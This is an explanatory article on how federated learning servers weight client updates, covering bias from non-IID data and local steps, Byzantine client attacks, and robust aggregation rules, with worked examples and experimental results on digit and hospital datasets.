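# Bias and convergence of weighted model aggregation in federated learning with non-IID data and malicious clients

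## How a server weights client models, and what can bias the result

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the phones, hospitals or companies that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the parameters to a central server. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". The paper focused on phones because typed messages and photographs make good training data for keyboards and photo apps, but people have reasons not to upload them.

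The server must decide how much each client's update counts without seeing the data behind it. Client i's aggregation weight, w_i, is its update's share of the combined update. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Bad weights may not cause any visible failure in training, because the model can converge smoothly to a point where it works well for some clients and poorly for others. Choosing weights is hardest when clients hold different kinds of data and some clients are malicious, because an honest client with unusual data can send an update that looks much like a malicious client's.

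### One round of federated averaging

The usual baseline is McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging algorithm (FedAvg). Let θ be the model's parameters, n the number of clients, and F_i(θ) the average loss on client i's data. The loss is a number that grows with the model's errors. A round runs as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model θ.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves its copy of the parameters a small distance the other way. The step size η sets that distance. Client i takes τ_i such local steps.
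3. The client sends back its update Δ_i, the model it ended with minus the model it received.
4. The server adds the weighted sum of the updates to the old model:

θ_new = θ + Σ w_i Δ_i

McMahan and colleagues set w_i to the client's share of all training examples, so a hospital with 900 of a federation's 1,000 records has a weight of 0.9. If every client takes exactly one step on its full data, the round is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss Σ w_i F_i(θ), because a weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of the weighted sum. Clients take several steps per round to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with synchronised gradient descent.

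Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a bad model. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" reports that this happened with two digit classifiers trained from different random starting points. When both classifiers began from the same starting point and trained on separate samples of 600 digits, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every round from one shared model.

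If each client held a random sample of the training data, each F_i would be an unbiased estimate of the overall loss. But a person's phone holds that person's photographs, and a clinic sees its own kind of patient. Data whose distribution differs between clients in this way is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) tested FedAvg without malicious clients and found that it matched centralised training when the data was split randomly. With only two classes of image per client, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell by 14.5 percentage points. With one class per client, it fell by 37 to 51 points, depending on batch size and the number of local passes.

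### Three clients and a formula for the bias

A model with a single parameter is enough to show what weights do. Take three honest clients with losses

F_i(θ) = ½(θ − a_i)², where a_1 = 0, a_2 = 0, a_3 = 6.

Client i's own loss is lowest at θ = a_i. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 2. If the server drops the third client and splits the weight between the other two, the minimum moves to θ = 0. That run looks excellent from the server's side because the updates shrink to zero and both remaining clients reach zero loss. However, the third client's loss is 18, compared with 8 under the equal-weight model.

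Now let p_i be the weights the server intends and w_i the weights that actually operate. The gradient of Σ w_i F_i(θ) is θ − Σ w_i a_i, which is zero at θ = Σ w_i a_i. The intended minimum is Σ p_i a_i. Subtracting gives

bias = Σ (w_i − p_i) a_i

For the dropped client the differences w_i − p_i are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3, and the bias is −1/3 × 6 = −2.

Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the differences sum to zero, and adding the same constant to every a_i leaves the bias unchanged. Only the spread of the a_i matters. If all three clients wanted the same θ, no choice of weights could do any harm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound:

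bias² ≤ [Σ (w_i − p_i)² / p_i] × [Σ p_i (a_i − ā)²], where ā = Σ p_i a_i.

The first factor measures how far the weights have moved, and the second measures how much the clients disagree. In the example, the factors are ½ and 8, and their product equals the squared bias, 4. For losses that are not quadratic, the minimum has no such simple formula, but the error in a single combined gradient has the same form, Σ (w_i − p_i)∇F_i(θ), where ∇ denotes the gradient. Aggregation bias can refer to the gap between the combined updates or the gap between the minima they lead to.

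### Unequal numbers of local steps

The server can apply exactly the weights it intended and still end up with others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, traced this to clients that take different numbers of local steps. When the step size is small, a client that takes τ_i steps returns an update of roughly −ητ_i∇F_i(θ). More steps make a longer update, so the weights that operate are

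w_i = p_i τ_i / Σ p_j τ_j

For quadratic losses like those above and equal intended weights, they proved that FedAvg converges to Σ τ_i a_i / Σ τ_i. The proof assumes exact gradients, every client present in every round, and a sufficiently small step size. If the third client takes four steps while the others take one, the model converges to 24/6 = 4 instead of 2. A smaller step size does not remove this bias. At η = 0.1 the exact limit is 3.79, and it gets closer to 4 as η shrinks.

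By default, clients in FedAvg take different numbers of local steps. Each client makes the same number of passes over its data, so a client with ten times the data takes ten times the steps. If the server also weights clients by dataset size, that client has about a hundred times the influence instead of the intended ten. Fast devices also gain influence when rounds last a fixed time, because they take more steps.

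Their general theorem covers smooth losses that need not be convex, with unbiased gradient noise of bounded variance and a bound G on how far the clients' gradients spread (the exact definition comes with the error floor, below). Training then reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, of the wrong objective Σ w_i F_i. On the intended objective, the squared gradient norm is at most a term that vanishes with training plus

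2χ²G², where χ² = Σ (p_i − w_i)² / w_i.

The χ²G² term has the same two factors as the bound for the toy example. Wang and colleagues constructed a problem in which an error of this order remains, so the term is not an artefact of the proof. The theorem covers only distorted weights. If an intended client ends up with w_i = 0, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

FedNova corrects for differences in how many local steps clients take by dividing each client's update by its number of steps before averaging, then rescaling the sum by a common factor. It was tested on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds, with 16 clients whose mix of classes differed sharply. When clients made two passes over their data per round (between 16 and 408 steps each), FedNova raised test accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%, and from 65.3% to 73.3% when clients used momentum (steps that carry over part of the previous direction).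 When the number of passes varied at random between two and five, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.2%. The gain disappeared when clients also used SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each local step with information about the other clients, as accuracy was 74.7% with or without the new weights. FedNova also relies on clients to report correctly how they normalised their updates, which is reasonable only if the clients are honest.

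### Several local steps at a fixed step size

Giving every client the same number of local steps removes the bias caused by unequal step counts, but FedAvg can still miss the optimum. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* that FedAvg with more than one local step and a fixed step size can converge to a suboptimal point, even with exact gradients and every client participating.

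The three clients above do not show the effect because their losses have equal curvature. If the third client's loss is instead 2(θ − 6)², which has four times the curvature, the equal-weight optimum becomes 4. A client whose loss has curvature h, taking τ steps of size η, moves a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^τ of the way to the value that minimizes its own loss. When τ = 1, this fraction is ηh, which is proportional to the curvature, so FedAvg reaches the optimum. With more steps, the third client covers most of its distance early while the other two keep moving, so its relative influence on the average falls.

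| Local steps τ | Step size η | Where FedAvg settles | Distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 or 0.1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.18 | 0.82 |
| very many | 0.01 or 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last row each client has simply gone to its own minimum, and the server averages 0, 0 and 6.

At small step sizes the distance grows in proportion to (τ − 1)η, matching the form of the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved. They constructed a regularised linear regression, smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero), on which FedAvg ends at least a constant times (τ − 1)η away from the solution, relative to the solution's size. This example rules out a general guarantee, but not every problem has this error, and the one with the original three clients does not.

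The same work also shows that FedAvg can converge on non-IID data. If the step size η decays roughly as 1/t, where t counts local steps, the expected gap between FedAvg's loss and the minimum shrinks as 1/T after T steps. This result requires every client's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, the noisy gradients to have bounded variance and size, and the number of local steps per round to grow no faster than √T. It also assumes that every client takes the same number of steps. Neural networks are not strongly convex, but decaying the step size is still a sensible remedy because this bias is proportional to η. Shrinking η does not remove the bias from unequal step counts.

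Much of this is more exact now. *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, a 2025 study of the resting points of local training, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), bounds the distance from above for strongly convex quadratics, in terms of step size, local steps and curvature. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, found the exact price of local steps in the worst case. The setting is quadratic losses with curvatures between μ and L. Let ζ be the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the optimum, and let c be a bound on the condition number of the combined update, the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. A lower c means fewer rounds. Among updates that scale each client's gradient by a common function of curvature, the smallest worst-case bias is

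ζ (L − μc) / (2μL√c), for c between 1 and L/μ,

and ordinary local gradient descent attains it when η is at most 1/L. At c = L/μ, where local work has bought no speed, the bias is zero. The steepened example has μ = 1, L = 4 and ζ = √32. Five local steps at η = 0.1 bring c down from 4 to 2.25, and the formula then allows a bias of up to 0.824. The actual one is 0.822, so the toy problem is close to the worst there is.

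Methods that keep extra information between rounds are not subject to this trade-off. Wang notes that SCAFFOLD and FedSplit change the local steps in ways that preserve the true optimum. According to *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026), noisy local updates can also bias the result, even when all clients have the same objective.

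### Malicious clients

McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the problems a deployed system must handle, but did not address them. Later work calls such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses the standard model, in which a fixed set of clients may send any update, may collude, and may even know the state of every other client. Let f of the n clients be malicious in this sense. The server may know f, or a bound on it, but not which clients are malicious. Clients with faulty hardware or software bugs also count, since the definition does not depend on intent.

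A malicious client has no loss worth minimising, so the server's goal becomes the honest objective, the average loss over the set H of n − f honest clients:

F_H(θ) = (1/(n − f)) Σ F_i(θ), summing over i in H.

In the bias formula, p_i is 1/(n − f) for an honest client and 0 for a malicious one. The server cannot apply these weights because it does not know which clients are honest.

Fixed weights of any kind are hopeless here. Suppose client n is malicious, has weight w_n > 0, and wants the server's weighted sum to equal some vector U. It sends

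(U − Σ w_i Δ_i) / w_n, summing over the other clients,

and the sum comes out as U. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved on these lines that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one malicious client. An attacker who knows nothing of the other updates loses precision but can still send something enormous. Add a fourth client to the original three, each with weight ¼. At θ = 2 the honest gradients are 2, 2 and −4 and cancel exactly. If the newcomer sends 400, the average is 100 and the model leaves the optimum at once.

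An update that large is easy to spot, but attackers have subtler options. In label flipping, a client trains normally on falsified labels. With C classes numbered from 0, it relabels class y as C − 1 − y, so in digit recognition 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) classes this as data poisoning and distinguishes it from sign flipping, in which the client trains on true data but sends −Δ_i instead of Δ_i, pushing the model toward higher loss. Other attackers send random noise.

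The attacks that most exploit non-IID data send updates that fall within the normal variation among honest clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes two of them. In inner-product manipulation, malicious clients send a small negative multiple of the average honest update, such as −0.5 times it. This update is short enough to pass a check on its length but still pulls the sum in the opposite direction. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, malicious clients shift the honest mean in each coordinate by z standard deviations, with z small enough for the result to look ordinary. This attack can do more damage when honest clients differ more. For example, if the honest values in one coordinate are 0, 0 and 6, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 2.83. With z = 1, a malicious client sends −0.83, which is closer to the mean than the honest value of 6. If the honest values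 were 1.9, 2 and 2.1, the same z would shift the value by only 0.08.

Karimireddy and colleagues added the mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client. No test of a single update can detect this, because each malicious update matches one an honest client sent. With f malicious clients among n, plain averaging raises the copied client's weight from 1/n to (f + 1)/n, and the other clients' combined share falls. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a variant that copies an honest outlier with many other honest updates around it, so that the presence of more extreme honest clients makes the copies harder to detect.

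### Rules that limit what a few updates can do

A robust aggregation rule replaces the weighted sum with an aggregate that a minority of arbitrary updates cannot move far. Five such rules recur in the literature. In their definitions, x_1, …, x_n are the updates the server receives, and x_i(k) is coordinate k of x_i.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately:

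Med(k) = median of x_1(k), …, x_n(k)

The result need not equal any update that a client sent.

The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. If y_1 ≤ … ≤ y_n are the sorted values of coordinate k,

TM(k) = (y_(f+1) + … + y_(n−f)) / (n − 2f)

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's update and uses it alone. For each j it adds up the squared distances from x_j to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it returns the update with the smallest total:

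Krum = x_j for the j that minimises Σ ‖x_j − x_i‖², summing over those neighbours.

In terms of aggregation weights, one client has w_i = 1 and the rest have 0.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

GM = the v that minimises Σ ‖v − x_i‖

Unless v coincides with one of the updates, setting the gradient of that sum to zero shows that v is a weighted average of the updates, with w_i proportional to 1/‖v − x_i‖. Distant clients therefore get smaller weights, but never zero. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a version in which each client's distance has its own weight. It computes v with a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly updates the weights and the average until v stops changing.

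Centered clipping starts from a guess v at the average and shortens any update that lies further than a radius r from it:

CC = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, r/‖x_i − v‖)

A single client can move the result at most r/n from the guess, and f malicious clients together can move it at most fr/n. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduces this rule and combines it with momentum at the clients, which averages out gradient noise over time.

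Most of the early theory assumed that honest clients draw their data from one distribution. Under that assumption, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the trimmed mean an error of order (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns), up to logarithmic factors, when each client holds s examples. The error goes to zero as clients collect more data, because honest updates then cluster closely and a harmful update stands out. Updates from non-IID clients stay spread out however much data each client has. If three honest clients send the values 0, 0 and 6, the median and Krum both return 0, the same result as dropping the third client.

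### Gradient dissimilarity and the error floor

Any guarantee for such a rule needs some measure of how much honest clients differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, a condition already common in work without attackers. It holds if, for every θ,

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇F_i(θ) − ∇F_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F_H(θ)‖², summing over i in H.

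The left side is the variance of the honest gradients around their mean. G² bounds this variance at the optimum, where the mean gradient is zero, and B allows it to grow as the model moves away from the optimum. The original three clients satisfy the condition with G² = 8 and B = 0 because their gradients differ by the same amounts at every θ.

Most earlier robustness theory set B = 0, and the few works that allowed a positive B did not give tight bounds. Allouah and colleagues showed that B = 0 covers few cases. In least-squares regression with two honest clients holding one data point each, the clients' gradients at θ can be θ and 0. Their variance is then θ²/4, which no constant G² can bound for all θ. The squared mean gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. The steepened example also requires a positive B, and G² = 64 with B = 1 is sufficient.

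The bounded-spread assumption in FedNova's theorem is the same inequality, but it must hold for every choice of weights, not only equal ones. When there are no attackers, convergence can now be proved without this bound. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, analysed FedAvg when the server samples clients uniformly at random. They proved that the gradient norm goes to zero under decaying step sizes with no bound on dissimilarity. The bound is still necessary when there are attackers, because if honest clients may differ without limit, a malicious client can pass for an honest one whatever it sends.

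The part of the error that remains however long training runs is the error floor. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a theorem that separates it cleanly from the rest. They assign an aggregation rule a robustness coefficient κ: whichever n − f of the updates are the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and their mean is at most κ times their variance. Suppose the losses are smooth with constant L, clients send exact gradients, B = 0 and the step size is 1/L. After T rounds the server keeps the model, θ_out, at which the aggregated gradient was smallest. Then

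‖∇F_H(θ_out)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(F_H(θ_0) − F_min)/T

where θ_0 is the starting model and F_min the lowest possible honest loss. The second term shrinks with more rounds. The first is the floor, and like the one in FedNova's theorem it is a constant times G².

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on f. For the trimmed mean, κ is (6f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f)). One malicious client in 100 gives a floor of about G²/4. Four in 17 give about 15G², which permits an error much larger than the disagreement among honest clients. These are worst-case constants, and measured errors may be far smaller. A better rule can lower the floor, but no rule can guarantee zero error when honest clients differ and even one client is malicious.

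## Median and Krum on unevenly distributed digits

In the toy example with clients at 0, 0 and 6, the median and Krum returned 0, so the client at 6 had no influence. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same exclusion when they trained neural networks on handwritten digits. Robust rules ignored honest clients with rare digits even when no client was malicious. A few malicious clients could do further damage just by copying an honest one.

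### Clients split between +1 and −1

The starting example has 2m + 1 honest clients, and client i holds the value (−1)^i. With m = 10, eleven clients hold −1 and ten hold +1. The mean is −1/21, or about −0.05, but the median is −1. The geometric median is also −1, because in one dimension it equals the median.

Krum also returns −1. With f = 0, it picks the client with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 19 nearest neighbours. A client at −1 has ten neighbours at distance 0 and nine at a squared distance of 4, for a total of 36. A client at +1 has nine at distance 0 and ten at a squared distance of 4, for a total of 40.

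Non-negative weights that sum to 1 can produce −1 only if every client at +1 has weight zero, so a majority of one client gets all the weight. If client i's loss is ½(θ − a_i)², where a_i is its value, training with any of these rules settles at θ = −1. The ten clients at +1 have a loss of 2 and the eleven at −1 have a loss of 0, whereas at the mean every client's loss would be close to ½. Adding clients in pairs, one at −1 and one at +1, brings the mean closer to 0 but leaves the output at −1.

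The robustness coefficient κ from the error-floor theorem predicts which rules have this problem. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists its value for the common rules. With no malicious clients, κ is 6 for Krum and 4 for both medians, but 0 for the trimmed mean and centered clipping. A κ of 0 means the rule returns the honest average exactly. The positive values are upper bounds and might only reflect loose proofs, but the example shows that the error is real. With 21 clients, the median's squared error is 0.91 times the variance of the honest values.

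### Why a larger batch does not help

Two honest clients can send different updates because they happened to draw different examples, or because their data differ. Suppose a single-example gradient has variance σ² within a client, each batch contains b examples, and the clients' full gradients have variance G² around their mean. The honest updates then have a total variance of about

σ²/b + G².

A larger batch shrinks only the first term. Suppose every client draws from one shared pool, half +1 and half −1. With one example per batch, each client sends +1 or −1, and the median is one of these values. With 100 examples, a client's average is typically within 0.1 of zero, and so is the median. But if each client holds only one of the values, its average is exactly +1 or −1 at any batch size.

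In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, 16 clients held random shares of a digit dataset in which each class was half the size of the one before. With one image per batch and no attackers, Krum and both medians reached only 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two largest classes. Gradients from single images cluster by digit, and these rules return a value from the largest clusters. The trimmed mean and centered clipping did not have this limit. Larger batches solve the problem in this setting because every client's batch then contains a mixture of digits.

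Momentum has the same limit as batch size, because it removes noise but leaves the differences between clients in place.

### Ten digits and no attackers

For the non-IID version, Karimireddy and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They kept a smaller fraction of the images for each successive digit, so that the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the least common. They then sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted list into equal pieces and gave each client one piece. The number of clients is 20 in the main text but 24 in the appendix.

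A ratio of 500 across ten classes makes each class about half the size of the one before. With 20 clients, about ten hold only the most common digit and about five hold only the second. The last two clients hold all six of the rarest digits.

The clients trained a small convolutional network for 4,500 rounds, using 32 images per client per round and no momentum. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

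| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79 ± 0.10 | 98.75 ± 0.02 |
| Krum | 97.95 ± 0.25 | 89.90 ± 4.75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 ± 0.22 | 80.36 ± 0.05 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 ± 0.08 | 82.60 ± 0.84 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 ± 0.10 | 98.78 ± 0.06 |

The test set has the same imbalance as the training set, so a model's score is a rough indication of how many digits it learned. The two largest classes make up about 75% of the images and the three largest about 87.5%. Both medians score between these two figures, and Krum scores slightly above 87.5%. Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. On a test set with equal classes, such a model would score only 20% to 30%. The clients with the other digits took part in every round, but the final model misclassified most of their images.

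The imbalance also makes the high scores less informative. A model that was perfect on the six largest classes and always wrong on the other four would score about 98.5%. Averaging and centered clipping clearly learned more digits than the medians did, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they learned the rarest ones.

The IID column may not be a fair comparison either. The appendix lists both equal and 500-to-1 class sizes for this experiment. If the IID runs used equal classes, some of the drop comes from the imbalance itself, although averaging lost almost nothing.

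Centered clipping does well here probably because it hardly clips. The radius was 10, and if most honest updates lie within that distance of the server's estimate, the rule is almost the same as plain averaging. This fits its κ of 0 when there are no attackers.

### Copying an honest client

The mimic attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client, creates an imbalance even when the classes are equal in size. Karimireddy and colleagues have the attackers observe the honest updates for about one pass over the data to find the direction in which the updates vary most. The attackers then copy a client that lies far out in that direction.

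The ±1 example shows why this hurts the median more than the average. Suppose 20 honest clients are split evenly between +1 and −1, and five malicious clients copy one of those at +1. The server receives 15 values of +1 and 10 of −1. The average moves from 0 to 0.2. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1.

Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The classes were balanced this time, but the honest clients again held sorted data, with about two clients per digit. Even averaging scores lower than in the previous table because training lasted only 600 rounds.

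| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.20 ± 0.21 | 92.73 ± 0.32 |
| Krum | 90.36 ± 0.25 | 37.33 ± 6.78 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 ± 0.12 | 64.27 ± 3.70 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 ± 0.25 | 78.93 ± 9.27 |
| Centered clipping | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 91.53 ± 0.06 |

On non-IID data, plain averaging beat every robust rule. Under averaging, the copied update has a total weight of 6/25, or 24%, and every other honest client has 4%, down from 5% without attackers. This distorts the objective but keeps all ten digits in it. Krum gives one update all the weight in each round, so if it keeps selecting the copied client, the others get no weight. In a simulation with random vectors of +1s and −1s, Krum and both medians again had larger errors than averaging at every setting tested.

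Krum selects a single client in each round, so the weights it assigns to clients are easy to observe. In another run with 20 clients, a few of which flipped their labels, Karimireddy and colleagues recorded Krum's selections and found that it almost always chose a malicious client.

The server cannot detect a copied update by testing updates one at a time. It could look for exact duplicates and keep only one of each, but slightly altered copies would pass that check. However, the attack requires access to another client's update before the round closes. Attackers have this access under the standard Byzantine model, but an attacker who controls a few phones may not.

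Despite these results, averaging is not a defence, because one large enough update can still move the average anywhere. Averaging works well against Mimic because every malicious update in that attack is of ordinary size. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy, which averages small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule.

### Partly sorted digits

Sorting all the data by digit is close to the most extreme split possible. Wang and colleagues repeated the mimic attack on MNIST with a milder split, distributing part of the training data at random and sorting only the rest. They also used strong momentum (0.99), 1,500 rounds and a revised version of Krum, with 20 clients in total.

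| Malicious clients | Share of data sorted | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 93.57 ± 0.74 | 88.25 ± 4.38 |
| 6 | 50% | 92.37 ± 0.37 | 91.27 ± 1.24 |
| 7 | 50% | 92.11 ± 0.94 | 65.00 ± 47.88 |
| 6 | 60% | 90.56 ± 0.55 | 71.34 ± 37.45 |
| 6 | 70% | 91.27 ± 1.64 | 60.11 ± 43.06 |

The median stayed above 90% throughout, even though the malicious share was higher than in the test where it had scored 64.27%. The two experiments differ in the split, the momentum and the length of training, so it is unclear which of these raised its score. Krum remained unreliable. Its mean was 65% with a standard deviation of 48 points, which implies that some runs failed completely while others went well.

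Small benchmarks like this can refute the idea that Krum or the median is harmless when all clients are honest, because one counterexample is enough. Researchers can also vary how much the clients disagree while keeping the images and the network fixed, which they cannot do in a real federation. But an artificial split does not show how often a deployed system will exclude honest clients, or how much accuracy it will lose as a result. Few real clients hold a single class, and their data can differ in ways that sorting by label does not reproduce, such as when hospitals use different scanners. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* looks for the exclusion of honest clients in data from real medical institutions.

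Centered clipping also looks less secure outside the original tests. Wang and colleagues proved that it has a bias of its own when honest clients differ and malicious updates are large. Let δ = f/n be the malicious fraction and V the variance of the honest updates. If all the malicious updates push in the same direction and the server uses the radius that the theory prescribes, the squared error is

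δV / (1 − 2δ),

provided δ is small enough for the theorem to apply. With five malicious clients out of 25, this is a third of the honest variance.

They also proved that centered clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for nearby updates and linearly for distant ones. In their half-sorted MNIST test, the Huber rule reached over 96% accuracy under the mimic attack with five malicious clients. When the five clients flipped the signs of their updates instead, its accuracy was 9.82%, about the same as random guessing. The median reached 93.63% under the same sign-flipping attack.

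### Honest gradients that cluster away from their mean

The digit experiments built a majority cluster by hand, but Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for one in ordinary federated training in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (AAAI 2025). They ran FedAvg without attackers on three image datasets and examined the gradients in six randomly chosen rounds of each run. In each dataset, a large group of gradients lay close together and away from the overall mean, with the others scattered further out, a pattern they called gradient skew.

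Two of the datasets were split artificially, using a random procedure that concentrates each class on a few clients. CIFAR-10 was divided among 100 clients and ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, among 50. The third, FEMNIST, contains handwritten characters from 3,597 people, and each writer is a client. FEMNIST is the most useful of the three for judging real federations, because the differences between its clients come from the writers.

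The evidence for skew is a set of plots, with no numerical measure of its size. The researchers reduced high-dimensional gradients to two dimensions using locally linear embedding, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. This method is nonlinear, so, as they point out, the plotted mean need not be the mean of the plotted points. Some of the apparent distance between the cluster and the mean could therefore come from the projection.

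The median of skewed data generally differs from the mean. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives a one-dimensional example with density 3/x⁴ for x above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, and the gap remains however many samples the server collects. Most robust rules use closeness to other updates as a sign of honesty. If the honest updates are skewed, these rules give more weight to the dense group and less to outlying clients, who may be the only ones with certain kinds of data.

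Liu and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by placing malicious updates inside the dense group. With 20% of clients malicious, they compared this attack with six earlier ones, including mimic. Each cell below gives accuracy under the most damaging earlier attack, then under the new one. Multi-Krum averages several updates that score well on Krum's test instead of using only the best one.

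| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.55 → 42.90 | 52.66 → 27.24 | 62.06 → 22.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.20 → 48.29 | 51.41 → 42.98 | 58.38 → 55.19 |
| Geometric median | 53.61 → 52.92 | 59.71 → 43.30 | 66.19 → 39.43 |
| Centered clipping | 51.00 → 50.67 | 11.35 → 8.33 | 72.12 → 18.88 |

The effect varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the new attack added less than a point of damage for three of these four rules. On FEMNIST, three of them lost between 27 and 53 points, while the coordinate-wise median lost only three. Liu and colleagues suggest that skew is stronger on FEMNIST and ImageNet-12, but this is a guess without a measure of skew. They tried eight strengths of their own attack and reported the most damaging, which favours it in the comparison. The results include no run with plain averaging or without attackers, so they don't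 show how much accuracy the robust rules lose on their own.

Mimic did little harm on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum scored 83.15% under it and the geometric median 83.87%, among the best results for either rule under any attack. This may be because the server sampled only ten of thousands of clients per round, so a copied client would seldom appear in consecutive rounds. On ImageNet-12, centered clipping scored between 11% and 21% under all six earlier attacks. Its radius was again 10, which worked on digits but may have been wrong for a larger network.

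Researchers still regard the underlying problem as unsolved. *LEAN* (2026), a method for federated fine-tuning when clients have poor connections and different data, describes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as brittle when honest clients' data differ. It assumes that all participants are honest to avoid having to distinguish malicious clients from unusual ones.

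## Weighting by dataset size in three hospital networks

Federated averaging weights clients by dataset size, which can give one institution in a hospital network most of the weight. Adnan Malkani's audit, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness*, measured what happens when robust aggregation rules use the same weights. It covers three medical datasets from FLamby, a benchmark that divides records by the institution or region they came from.

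| Dataset | Clients | Largest client | Smallest client | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Heart-Disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 199 records (40.9%) | Switzerland, 30 (6.2%) | accuracy |
| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | 6 regions | Northeast, 248 (28.6%) | Canada, 40 (4.6%) | C-index |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 6 centres | centre 0, 9,930 (53.4%) | centre 5, 351 (1.9%) | balanced accuracy |

TCGA-BRCA contains survival data from cancer patients. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions. Balanced accuracy counts each lesion type equally, however rare it is.

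Malkani tested plain averaging, both medians, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, centered clipping and Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean. Malkani ran each method with and without size weights, except Krum, which returns a single update. The audit consisted of 54,214 training runs, with 20 random seeds for most configurations. Each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker, because choosing attackers at random would have hidden differences between hospitals.

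An attack by a large hospital does two things at once. The federation receives harmful updates, and it also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate the two, Malkani trained controls in which the attacker was simply absent. The remaining hospitals processed the same batches in the same order as in the attacked run, except under the Gaussian noise attack. The change in score then splits into

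attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control),

where the first bracket is the data loss and the second is the attack damage.

Some aggregation methods need more clients than a small federation has. Krum and Multi-Krum need n ≥ 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so neither can tolerate one attacker among four hospitals. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, or seven clients for one attacker, and was invalid on all three datasets. With four clients and f = 1, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, which makes it identical to the median.

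### How 53.4% of the data gives full control

With one attacker among six centres, every rule except Bulyan passes these checks on ISIC2019. But the size weights cause a different problem by making the weighted median return centre 0's value in every coordinate. A weighted median sorts the clients' values in one coordinate, adds up their weights starting from the lowest value, and returns the value at which the total passes one half. Centre 0 has a weight of 0.534 and the other five total 0.466, so the clients below centre 0 can never reach one half by themselves, and adding centre 0 always takes the total past it.

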